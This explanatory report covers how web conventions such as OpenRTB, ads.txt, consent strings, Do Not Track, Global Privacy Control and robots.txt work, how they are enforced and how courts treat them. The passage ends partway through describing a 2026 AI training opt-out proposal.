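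Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found in 2019 that companies built very detailed profiles and that these were "repeatedly shared among hundreds of organisations for any one bid request". In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against the practice, estimated that the auctions broadcast data about people in the United States and Europe 178 trillion times a year. It called this a low estimate, which seems right because PubMatic alone now processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day, or nearly a quadrillion a year. PubMatic's count, however, is worldwide and includes requests that contain little information about anyone.

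Exchanges have begun to limit the volume of requests because handling it costs them money. Since April 2026 PubMatic has charged publishers a tenth of a cent per thousand requests above a cap. The same month Amazon contributed software to the IAB Tech Lab that lets buyers announce in advance which requests they do not want. These measures should reduce the number of copies of readers' data that go out, though nobody designed them for privacy.

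### From second price to first price

If one bidder offers $5 for an ad slot and another offers $3, the $5 bidder wins. It pays $3.01 in a second-price auction, one cent more than the runner-up's bid, and $5 in a first-price auction.

The pricing rule also changes how people bid. In a second-price auction, a bidder who values the slot at $5 can bid $5, because its own bid decides only whether it wins, and the rival's bid sets the price. In a first-price auction, the same bidder would gain nothing by winning at $5, so it tries to guess the rival's bid and offers less, perhaps $3.50. Buyers' software now does this automatically, a practice called bid shading.

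Second price was the norm for about a decade. Header bidding undermined it from around 2015. Publishers put code into their pages that asks several exchanges for offers at the same time, and then pass the best offer to their ad server, the program that decides which ad fills each slot. Each exchange still ran its own auction, and the ad server compared the results:

| | Exchange 1 | Exchange 2 |
|---|---|---|
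| Bids received | $5.00 and $3.00 | $4.00 and $3.50 |
| Offer to the publisher under second price | $3.01 | $3.51 |
| Offer to the publisher under first price | $5.00 | $4.00 |

When both exchanges run second-price auctions, Exchange 2 wins the slot even though the highest bidder is in Exchange 1. If Exchange 1 alone switches to first price, its $5 offer beats Exchange 2's $3.51. Each exchange therefore had a reason to switch whatever the others did, and buyers wanted prices they could check. Display advertising moved to first-price auctions in 2018 and 2019. Publishers gained less than the table suggests, because buyers started bidding less than the slots were worth to them.

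The market switched from second-price to first-price auctions in about two years without a new format, because the "at" field already allowed for both. The default never changed, so a bid request that omits the field still indicates a second-price auction.

### A redesign that few companies adopted

The Tech Lab also tried to replace the format with OpenRTB 3.0, which reorganised the whole message and took account of header bidding. Because of header bidding, the exchange was no longer the only place where a sale was decided. The ad company Media.net announced in February 2019 that it would adopt version 3.0, and the final document is dated June 2020, but version 2.x is still the working standard.

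The Tech Lab's numbering policy helps explain why. A change after the decimal point, such as 2.4 to 2.5, should keep older software working, but a change to the first number need not. An exchange that moved to 3.0 would have had to keep sending 2.x messages to every bidder that had not moved, and a bidder that moved first would have found few exchanges using it. Each would have paid for two systems and gained almost nothing until most others followed. This is lock-in as Arthur described it, although it is hard to tell how much better 3.0 would have been.

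The Tech Lab kept improving the old version instead. Version 2.6 (April 2022) added support for the ad breaks in streamed television, and since November 2022 small updates have come out about once a month under the same version number. Google was the most important company to stay out of the consortium in 2010. It later offered the consortium's format, OpenRTB, alongside its own older bidding protocol for years, and in February 2025 it shut down the older protocol and kept OpenRTB.

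Google also failed to replace part of the system with Protected Audience, which kept information about a reader's interests on the reader's own device and ran part of the auction in the browser. OpenRTB gained two fields to support Protected Audience in early 2024, but too few companies adopted the technology, and Google retired it in October 2025.

### ads.txt, a small file with large buyers behind it

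Sellers could list any website as the source of a bid request. In 2017 the *Financial Times* found sellers on ten exchanges offering banner slots falsely labeled as being on its site, and video slots on fifteen, although it did not sell video ads through exchanges. It estimated that the fake slots were worth £1 million a month.

The Tech Lab released ads.txt that year. A publisher puts a text file on its site, much like robots.txt, which lists the accounts that may sell its slots:

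```
exchange.example, 4417, DIRECT
reseller.example, 902, RESELLER
```

The first line means that the publisher controls account 4417 at that exchange, and the second means that someone else may resell the publisher's slots through account 902. If a bidder receives a request for a slot on this site from account 5120, it checks the file, does not find the number and declines to bid. The check works because a fraudster can put a false address in a bid request but cannot edit the real publisher's file.

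Google announced that by the end of October 2017 its main tool for large advertisers would buy only from sellers listed in a publisher's ads.txt file, wherever the publisher had one, and other buying platforms set similar rules. A publisher could add the file in an afternoon without changing its other systems, and after that unlisted sellers could no longer sell its ad slots to those buyers. A Northeastern University team tracked ads.txt for 15 months and by 2019 found it on more than 60% of the sites in the web's top 100,000 that sold ads through these auctions. The file reduced fraud but did not end it, as the team also found major exchanges still trading in unauthorised slots.

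Companies on both sides of the auction had to rebuild working software before they could benefit from OpenRTB 3.0. Ads.txt took publishers little work, and a few gatekeepers gave them a reason to do it.

### Consent strings and the association behind them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. In April 2018, IAB Europe, the IAB's European counterpart, published the Transparency and Consent Framework. When a reader answers a consent pop-up, the pop-up's software records the choices in a short code called the consent string. The exchange copies the string into the bid request, and each bidder checks whether the reader has agreed to that company and to each purpose for which it wants to use the data.

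The framework's rules forbid passing data to companies with no legal basis to use it, but the string cannot enforce those rules. It travels in the same message as the data, so a bidder that ignores it already has the reader's IP address and the page's URL. Like robots.txt, it works only if the recipient chooses to respect it.

In February 2022 Belgium's data protection authority fined the Brussels-based association IAB Europe €250,000. It found that the pop-ups did not obtain valid consent and treated the association as a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. IAB Europe objected that it had only written a standard and never saw readers' data. It appealed, and a Belgian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance.

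In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and that an association can be a joint controller with its members even if it has no access to the data. On 14 May 2025 the Belgian Market Court annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds but reached much the same result and upheld the fine. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the consent strings only, and rejected the regulator's view that this responsibility extended to everything companies later did with the data through OpenRTB.

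IAB Europe's power over participants counted heavily against it. Companies had to accept its rules to take part, and it could suspend those that broke them. Koster had no such power over crawlers, and the IETF has none over users of its protocols. An industry body that enforces its standard to make it effective may therefore take on legal duties that a body without enforcement powers avoids.

In March 2026 a US federal judge approved a settlement in a privacy lawsuit against Google. It requires Google to offer its users a control that removes Google's encrypted user code, the phone's advertising ID and the IP address from bid requests about them before it sends them. The control also blocks cookie matching and makes the browser details less precise. Google introduced it in May. Readers who never find the setting get no benefit, and the settlement does not bind other exchanges.

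### Google's exchange in court

A common message format lets any bidder read any exchange's requests, but it does not determine who sees whose bids first. Google ran both the AdX exchange and the ad server that most publishers used. Under a practice called Last Look, AdX could see the best offer from header bidding before making its own, so it could beat a $3 offer by bidding a cent more.

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google. On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its ad server to its exchange, AdX. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, she noted that AdX had kept its fee at 20% for more than a decade, and cited an estimate that Google's ad server handled 91% of the ads shown worldwide through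 publishers' ad servers in 2022.

On 2 September 2026 Judge Brinkema refused the government's request to make Google sell AdX. She also rejected a possible later sale of the ad server and a demand that Google publish the code the server uses to make the final choice between bids. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that she thought a break-up too complex, saw no buyer lined up and expected AI to disrupt the market. According to Digiday, she had worried at trial that appeals could delay a sale for years, while rules on Google's conduct could take effect within a year.

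The court instead requires Google to connect AdX and its ad server to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding, and to send real-time AdX bids to rival ad servers. The Department of Justice (2026) calls this substantial relief. Prebid had been a voluntary project that publishers adopted partly to get around Google's preference for its own exchange, and connecting to it is now compulsory for Google. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen. Montoya considers the measures a good first step but notes that Google had proposed or accepted most of them.

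On 2 October the two sides filed a 41-page draft of the final judgment, with their competing versions side by side in square brackets (Rijo 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The government wants rivals to have access within six months, while Google wants twelve, and up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. The agreed text covers only ordinary display ads on websites, not mobile apps, video streams or social media. Brinkema had not signed the judgment by 6 October, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government may still challenge her refusal to order a sale.

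The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its ad business in September 2025. It believes that only selling part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). An American judge refused to order such a sale, but European law may still force it.

### Formats for AI agents that buy ads

Since 2025 ad companies have also been writing formats for AI agents. In October of that year a group of them launched the Ad Context Protocol, which lets an advertiser's agent ask a seller's system, in ordinary language, what it offers, and then set up and adjust a campaign. The protocol handles whole campaigns and leaves the sale of individual slots to the existing auctions. Benjamin Masse of Triton Digital, one of its backers, described OpenRTB as the "day trading" tier beneath it.

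The IAB Tech Lab published a draft of its Agentic RTB Framework in November 2025. The framework lets companies run their programs, including AI agents, on an exchange's own servers, which saves time in an auction that lasts a fraction of a second. The draft builds on OpenRTB's messages, so an agent taking part this way gets the same description of the reader as any other bidder.

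## Do Not Track and P3P: privacy signals that failed, and one that became law

Two privacy signals failed at the W3C. The first, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), let a website describe its privacy practices in codes that a browser could read. The second, Do Not Track, is a browser signal that lets a person ask companies not to follow them from site to site, but bidders in ad auctions are free to ignore it. A third signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), is technically almost a copy of Do Not Track, and companies in California now pay fines for ignoring it.

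### Codes that Internet Explorer accepted without checking

The W3C published P3P in 2002 as part of the industry's attempt to regulate itself. A website using P3P put its full privacy policy in a structured file. It could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes, with each cookie so the browser could quickly decide whether to accept the cookie.

Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser, gave sites a strong reason to send the codes. By default, versions 6 to 8 rejected any third-party cookie (one from a company other than the site the user was visiting) that came without a compact policy, or whose codes indicated that the company used identifying data without giving people a choice. But the browser looked only for unacceptable combinations of codes. It ignored codes that P3P did not define and did not check whether required ones were missing.

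Microsoft's own support website told developers how to get around the filter. Internet Explorer sometimes treated a site's own pages as third-party content when they appeared inside a frame, and Microsoft suggested sending the string CAO PSA OUR:

| What a compact policy had to cover | Code in Microsoft's string | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAO | People can see their contact details and some other data |
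| Purpose | PSA | Analysis that does not identify the person |
| Recipient | OUR | The site itself |
| How long the site keeps the data | none | |
| Categories of data | none | |

Under P3P's rules, leaving out a code meant denying the practice it described, so a site that sent this string in effect declared that it collected no data.

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how common faulty P3P compact policies were. In August 2010 their crawler visited 55,636 addresses, drawn from a privacy search engine's cache, holders of the TRUSTe privacy seal, the 100 most visited websites and 75 advertising networks. It collected compact policies from 33,139 of them. A script found errors in 11,176 policies (34%), which contained codes that did not exist, lacked required codes, or included codes that contradicted one another. Internet Explorer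 would have accepted the cookies that came with 98% of the faulty policies.

Most of the sample came from sites already known to use P3P, so the 34% error rate does not describe the whole web. A few hosts also account for many of the errors. Tripod, which hosted people's personal pages, supplied 23% of the faulty policies, and counting each domain only once lowers the error rate to 24%. But a script cannot check whether a well-formed policy is true. One error-free string came from a blog post that recommended it as a way past the filter, and it appeared 4,360 times. The team looked for the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They could find no policy for half of the sites, and none of the policies they did find matched the codes.

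Some large companies made little effort to comply. Amazon's compact policy was AMZN, which is not a P3P code. Facebook's covered only how it would settle disputes, and a year earlier it had contained only the word HONK. The privacy seal was little help, since 134 of the 391 seal holders with compact policies had errors in those policies.

In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding on the site that published it. The US Federal Trade Commission could probably have treated false P3P codes as deception, but by 2010 it had brought no cases over a machine-readable policy. Microsoft removed P3P support in Windows 10.

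Internet Explorer was a gatekeeper, and its rule led thousands of sites to send P3P codes. But it could not check whether the codes were accurate, because a browser cannot see what a company does with data on its servers. A bidder that reads ads.txt, by contrast, can check the account in a bid request against the publisher's own list.

### One line in a page request

Do Not Track did not require websites to publish anything. In 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a Firefox add-on that inserted one line into the message a browser sends when it asks for a page:

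```
GET /living-with-diabetes HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
DNT: 1
```

In the Do Not Track line, a 1 means the user does not want to be tracked and a 0 means the user agrees to it. If the line is missing, the user has expressed no preference. The browser sends the same line to every advertising company whose content appears on the page, so one setting reaches companies the user has never heard of. Like robots.txt and the ad industry's consent string, the line is only a request.

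Mozilla added the Do Not Track setting to Firefox early in 2011. Microsoft and Apple had added it to their browsers by April, and Google did so in November 2012, according to LWN. In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group to agree on what a company should do when it received the signal.

The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. American advertisers already ran an opt-out programme through the Digital Advertising Alliance. It stopped companies from choosing ads by a person's browsing history, but let them keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted the signal to stop the collection itself. The final text defines tracking as collecting data about someone's activity across sites that different parties control, and using or sharing it elsewhere. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), a separate document, sets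 out what a company should do to comply, but only as practices "to which a server may claim adherence".

### Microsoft turns the signal on by default

In February 2012 the advertisers' alliance promised at the White House that its members would honour a browser signal if users had chosen it themselves. A few months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send DNT: 1 unless the user turned it off. The alliance replied that such a signal reflected Microsoft's choice and its members did not have to honour it.

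Some people with no stake in advertising shared the objection. Roy Fielding, who had scolded the author of a web robot on the www-talk mailing list in 1994, was now an editor of the Do Not Track specification. He wrote a change to Apache, the most widely used web server software, that deleted the Do Not Track line from requests sent by Internet Explorer 10.

The default also made the signal much more expensive to honour. If a page view without tracking cookies earns 52% less, as in Google's 2019 experiment, a publisher that honours the signal for 5% of its readers loses 2.6% of its ad revenue, and one that honours it for 40% loses about 21%. With the 4% figure from the academic study, the second loss would be only 1.6%, but advertisers and publishers were not planning for so small a loss. Do Not Track became more costly to honour as more users switched it on, and a company that honoured it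 gained nothing when others did too, which is the opposite of Arthur's increasing returns.

It is hard to say how much the default mattered, because the advertisers also objected to the definition of tracking. The alliance left the W3C group in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the co-chair Peter Swire, who also doubted the group's prospects, left at about the same time. The W3C's chief executive promised to carry on "with renewed momentum". Consumer Watchdog adds that when the group polled its members, Microsoft's lawyer Amy Colando favoured continuing. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

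By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track header, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The W3C group closed on 17 January 2019, and the final version of W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* gives the lack of "sufficient deployment" as a reason for going no further. Apple removed the setting from Safari the following month. The University of Oxford (2020) points out that an unusual setting can make a browser easier to recognise, so turning on Do Not Track could make a user slightly easier to track.

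Since 2014, California law has required websites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track signals, and many have stated that they do not respond to them.

### A signal with a statute behind it

Researchers, privacy groups, publishers and the makers of some smaller browsers launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. A browser with the setting on adds the line Sec-GPC: 1 to its requests, and scripts on the page can also read the setting.

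| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the request | DNT: 1 | Sec-GPC: 1 |
| What it asks | Do not track me | Do not sell my data or share it for targeted ads |
| Who decided what that means | A W3C group, after years of dispute | California's legislature and regulators |
| Built into major browsers | All of them by the end of 2012 | Firefox from 2021, Edge from October 2026, Safari and Chrome in testing |
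| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Fines in California and some other states |

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, gave residents the right to stop a business from selling their personal information. From August 2020, state regulations required businesses to treat a browser-wide privacy control as a valid request to stop such sales. Global Privacy Control's (GPC's) designers wrote their signal to fit this existing duty. One of them, Ashkan Soltani, later became the first executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency.

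GPC restricts less than many supporters of Do Not Track wanted. A shop that receives the signal can still record what visitors do on its own site, but it needs a visitor's agreement to pass that record to an advertising company for use elsewhere.

Regulators also settled whether a signal counts if it is on by default. Colorado rejects a signal that comes switched on in a pre-installed browser, which would have ruled out Internet Explorer 10's, but accepts one from a tool that people chose because it was marketed as a way to opt out.

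### Fines for companies and a duty for browser makers

The first penalty came on 24 August 2022, after California's attorney general had examined more than 100 online retailers. Sephora, a cosmetics chain, let other companies install trackers on its website in return for advertising and analytics services, which the attorney general treated as a sale of customers' data. According to Hunton's *First CCPA Enforcement Action Settlement Announced by California AG*, the allegations included failing to tell customers about the sale, failing to process GPC requests, and failing to fix these problems within the 30 days the law then allowed. Sephora paid $1.2 million. The attorney general sent notices to other businesses the same day.

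In November 2026 CalPrivacy announced several more cases. FedEx agreed to pay $2.975 million, partly for not honouring opt-out signals (CalPrivacy, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). The off-road vehicle maker Polaris paid $910,986 after a joint investigation by CalPrivacy and Minnesota. Its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026). Hertz paid $1.55 million. These are small sums for companies of this size, and the accompanying orders may matter more. Hertz must test every quarter whether opt-outs work on different browsers and phones (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). CalPrivacy also told Filson, a clothing company, to stop passing data from people's devices to ad companies until it could certify that it complied.

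Compliance is still poor in places. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites that found Google ignoring the signal in 86% of cases. Such audits can usually detect which trackers load and which cookies they set, but not what a company does with the data afterwards, so the figure alone does not show how often anyone broke the law.

Until recently, Californians also had to find a browser or extension that could send the signal. Websites had to honour it, but browser makers did not have to offer it, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Will Impact* (2025) explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have covered phone operating systems as well as browsers, but in October 2025 he signed a narrower one, the Opt Me Out Act. From 1 January 2027, every browser must have a setting that sends an opt-out signal and is easy for "a reasonable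 person to locate and configure", as quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). A browser maker that provides the setting is not liable if a website ignores the signal.

Microsoft began adding the setting to Edge in October 2026, starting with American users (Marteklas 2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*). Apple's version appeared in a test release of Safari. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found that it worked but disliked its position in the Advanced tab, away from Apple's other privacy settings. CalPrivacy may have to decide whether a reasonable person would look for the setting there.

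The law leaves the signal's technical design to convention. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) covers any signal in a format businesses commonly use and recognise, and gives GPC as an example. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) opened the draft for comment until 20 January 2027. The draft rules would recognise GPC by name and require businesses to act on a signal before loading trackers that sell or share data.

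### How much of the difference the law explains

Do Not Track had far more browser support than GPC, so browser support cannot explain why GPC got further. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes the earlier failure to a lack of regulation rather than to implementation. The group welcomed the new law as the result of years of advocacy, so it has an interest in this account, but the sequence of events supports it. P3P suggests that regulation also needs enforcement. Regulators had agreed that its codes were binding, but sites kept sending meaningless ones because nobody enforced the agreement.

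Still, the two signals differ in more than their legal force. GPC makes a narrower request, and the law had defined its key terms before anyone sent it. Companies covered by the California law already had to provide an opt-out link, so they had some of the necessary systems. GPC's designers had also seen Do Not Track fail. If California had attached fines to Do Not Track in 2012, its courts might have spent years on the argument about tracking that had divided the W3C group.

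Do Not Track, the older signal, could have legal effect too. In 2023 a Berlin court ruled that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored the signal, because the signal can count as a valid objection under the GDPR. By then Apple had removed the setting from Safari, and hardly any companies checked for it.

*What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* (Gilbert, 2026) counts 23 US states with comprehensive privacy laws, more than half of which require or at least recommend that companies respect such signals. It is still unclear how far one opt-out should reach. According to *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026), Google's Chrome will probably offer a switch for the signal only where the law requires it. People elsewhere would then have the same browser, with the signal's code already written, but no switch to turn it on.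 This may soon provide a better comparison than Do Not Track does.

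## robots.txt from 2022 to 2026: the dispute over AI training

Since 2023, website owners have used robots.txt to ask AI companies not to train models on their pages. No American law imposes fines for ignoring these requests, although California can fine companies that ignore a browser signal about personal data. European law gives the requests some legal backing, and in October 2026 four large AI companies promised to read a new, shared opt-out in the file.

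ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than three months after the IETF published its robots.txt standard. Much of the text used to train early language models came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, but before ChatGPT few site owners had any reason to block it. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, and told site owners they could block it in robots.txt.

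Google followed in September with Google-Extended, a name that belongs to no crawler. Google's ordinary crawler still fetches the pages. As Rijo explains in *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), a rule for this name controls whether Google may use those pages to train its Gemini models and to ground answers in Gemini's apps. (Grounding means looking up web pages while composing an answer.)

Site owners already had robots.txt files and crawlers already read them, so the companies had very little to build. But Koster wrote the protocol to protect servers, and owners were now using it to limit AI training. Owners who let search engines in got visitors in return, whereas a model trained on a page may answer a reader's question without sending anyone to the site.

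### Why a list of names goes out of date

An owner who objected to training in 2023 would typically have added this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

A new crawler that a site's robots.txt does not name may fetch the whole site unless the asterisk group, which covers all unnamed crawlers, forbids it. The site's owner has to learn the crawler's name before adding it, and adding it does not remove pages from a model already trained on them. In July 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that hundreds of sites were excluding two names that Anthropic no longer used but did not list its active crawler, ClaudeBot. OpenAI uses separate names for training, for its search index and for pages that a ChatGPT user asks about, so an owner who wants readers from ChatGPT but objects to training has to allow some names and refuse others.

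The owner could instead exclude every crawler except those on a list, but that also shuts out new search engines, archives and researchers the owner has never heard of.

Many owners added rules anyway. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains that supply text to widely used training datasets. Within about a year, robots.txt rules came to restrict more than 28% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the most actively maintained sources in one of these datasets, C4. The figure for all of C4 was about 5%, because most of its text comes from rarely updated sites. By the start of 2026, BuzzStream, a marketing software company, found that 79% of 100 leading British and American news sites excluded at least one AI training crawler. Longpre's team worried that owners who block CCBot to stop a few large companies also remove their pages from datasets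 that academics use.

### Which crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, logged about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their own university, Duke, over 40 days early in 2025. They identified 130 bots by the names the bots gave. They also ran an experiment on one busy site, changing its robots.txt file every two weeks. In the first test version, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests. The second allowed access to only one directory, and the third allowed access to no pages. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's.

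The score is the share of a bot's requests that kept to the rule, so 1 means perfect compliance:

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data scrapers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Browsers that a program runs without a screen | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
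| Average for all bots | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The study's main result is that average compliance falls as the rules get stricter. Part of the fall probably comes from how the team scored compliance with the 30-second delay. Many bots already waited more than 30 seconds between requests before being asked to, and a bot that visited only once counted as compliant.

The AI data scrapers, which collect text for training, complied best with the strictest robots.txt file. GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 1, the maximum. Bytespider scored 0.03, and its operator, TikTok's owner ByteDance, had never promised to obey. An earlier, smaller test by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) had similar results. Seven AI crawlers visited their site. The six whose operators had promised to respect the file did so, and Bytespider did not.

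The AI search crawlers scored poorly in large part because of Applebot, which made far more requests than the others and scored 0.04 on the strictest file. Apple says it respects robots.txt, but its published policy is that Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file has a group for Googlebot and none for Applebot. The Duke file allowed Googlebot in. Under the 2022 standard, Applebot should have followed the asterisk group instead, so it broke the rule, but in a way Apple had announced.

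In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots did not request robots.txt, so they could hardly have followed its rules. On three other sites with mild restrictions, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, although the standard sets a limit of 24 hours.

Later figures come mostly from companies that sell to publishers. TollBit, which helps sites charge bots for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports figures from ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI companies' use of publishers' sites. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' properties in 30 days, and only 0.15%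 were for robots.txt. That is about 1.5 million requests for the file, or up to 1,000 per property per day, when one per crawler per day would satisfy the standard. The percentage is low mainly because the crawlers fetch so many pages, and it doesn't show whether they obeyed the file.

### Cloudflare starts to refuse

A site owner who doesn't trust crawlers to follow robots.txt can block them at the server. Few small sites have the staff to do this, but many use Cloudflare, which relays traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. A blocked crawler gets an error instead of the page, whether or not its operator follows robots.txt. Cloudflare recognises crawlers that identify themselves and tries to detect disguised ones from their behaviour.

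Robots.txt is hard to enforce against crawlers that disguise themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare's engineers set up new domains, excluded all crawlers in robots.txt, and then asked the AI search engine Perplexity about the pages. Perplexity answered in detail. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, requests arrived from programs posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT read the file and stopped. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with another company's traffic, and that a program fetching one page because a user has just asked about it is not a crawler. Outsiders can't settle the first point, but the second reflects a real gap in the convention, which Koster designed for robots that follow links on their own. Cloudflare also had an interest in the result, since it sells protection against bots and had begun testing a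 way to charge them per page.

Cloudflare is a weaker gatekeeper than a browser maker because a crawler can try to get in under a false name, which a certificate authority selling to the public can't do. Blocking also did little against Google, whose main crawler gathers pages both for search and for the AI answers above the search results, so a site owner who blocked it would have vanished from Google. Regulation changed that. By June 2026 Britain's competition authority had imposed a binding requirement, as PPC Land reports, and Google was testing a switch for site owners that covers AI features in search. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* mentions both its talks with the regulator and feedback from publishers.

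### What courts make of the file

In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in New York dismissed one of Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI, that ignoring the publisher's robots.txt rules amounted to circumventing a technological access control. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not control access to a lawn. The 2007 Healthcare Advocates ruling had treated the file as an access control because the Internet Archive's own servers normally enforced it, but nothing enforced Ziff Davis's file. On this reasoning, an American website owner gets more legal protection from a password or a block than from any wording in robots.txt. The ruling does not affect claims for copyright infringement itself.

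Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rightsholder has reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A robots.txt rule that meets this standard can therefore make otherwise permitted copying an infringement, and courts have had to decide what counts as appropriate.

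In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled on a claim by the publisher DPG Media against HowardsHome, a news monitoring company. DPG's robots.txt listed several AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. The court held that this did not reserve DPG's rights against HowardsHome. A list of named crawlers can therefore fail legally as well as technically, because it does not cover the crawlers it omits.

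In a German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiled links to images and their captions for AI training. The agency that offered his photo had banned automated downloading in its terms of use, in ordinary English. In 2024, the regional court in Hamburg suggested that such a sentence might count as machine-readable, since AI can read it. The appeal court disagreed in December 2025, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021, when LAION downloaded the photo, could act on such a sentence. Both courts ruled for LAION. After the second ruling, robots.txt looks safer for owners than a ban written in prose, provided the rule covers the crawler in question.

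The EU's AI Act then obliged developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do so. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as specified in the IETF's 2022 standard, and to respecting other widely used machine-readable signals. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, promising more than the standard requires, since compliance with the standard is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

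### Two years of definitions

None of this gave site owners a way to allow fetching but refuse training in general. The IETF set up its AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group in early 2025 to provide one. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, says in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the drafting of the EU Code helped prompt the group's creation.

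The group split the work into a vocabulary of uses and a method of attaching preferences to pages. The vocabulary has been the harder half, as its successive drafts show:

| Draft | Categories of use |
|---|---|
| IETF draft 02 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| IETF draft 03 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| IETF draft 06 (April 2026) | AI model training, search |
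| Draft 08 (September 2026) | AI training, AI use, search |

The latest version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines AI training as using a page "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". It defines AI use as giving such a model a page that the user did not supply directly, which covers most grounding. Search means choosing pages and sending people to them. Search results must link to the original page, and they may include excerpts only to help the user judge whether that page is relevant, while summaries don't count as search.

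Search was hard for the group to categorize because search engines also train AI models, for example to rank results. Under the draft, the preference for search overrides the preferences for the other two categories. If an owner refuses training but allows search, a search engine may still train a ranking model on the pages, as long as it uses that model only for search. If an owner says nothing, the preference is "unknown". If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. The draft says that it does not "ensure that preferences are followed" and that its text does not yet reflect the group's consensus.

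Others did not wait for the working group. In September 2025 Cloudflare published Content Signals, which adds a line to robots.txt stating separately whether a site allows search, AI training and AI input, and began adding it to the files it manages for 3.8 million domains. The next month Tremante and Romm submitted a version to the IETF as *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists another protocol, from a group of mostly American publishers and content delivery networks, and attributes the proliferation partly to the working group's slowness. Paul Keller, who co-edits the group's vocabulary, reviewed the field for the think tank Open Future in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026).

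### The announcement of 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a ten-page draft to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. Kelley's draft needs no new kind of line. The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group and puts a made-up name where a crawler's name would go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
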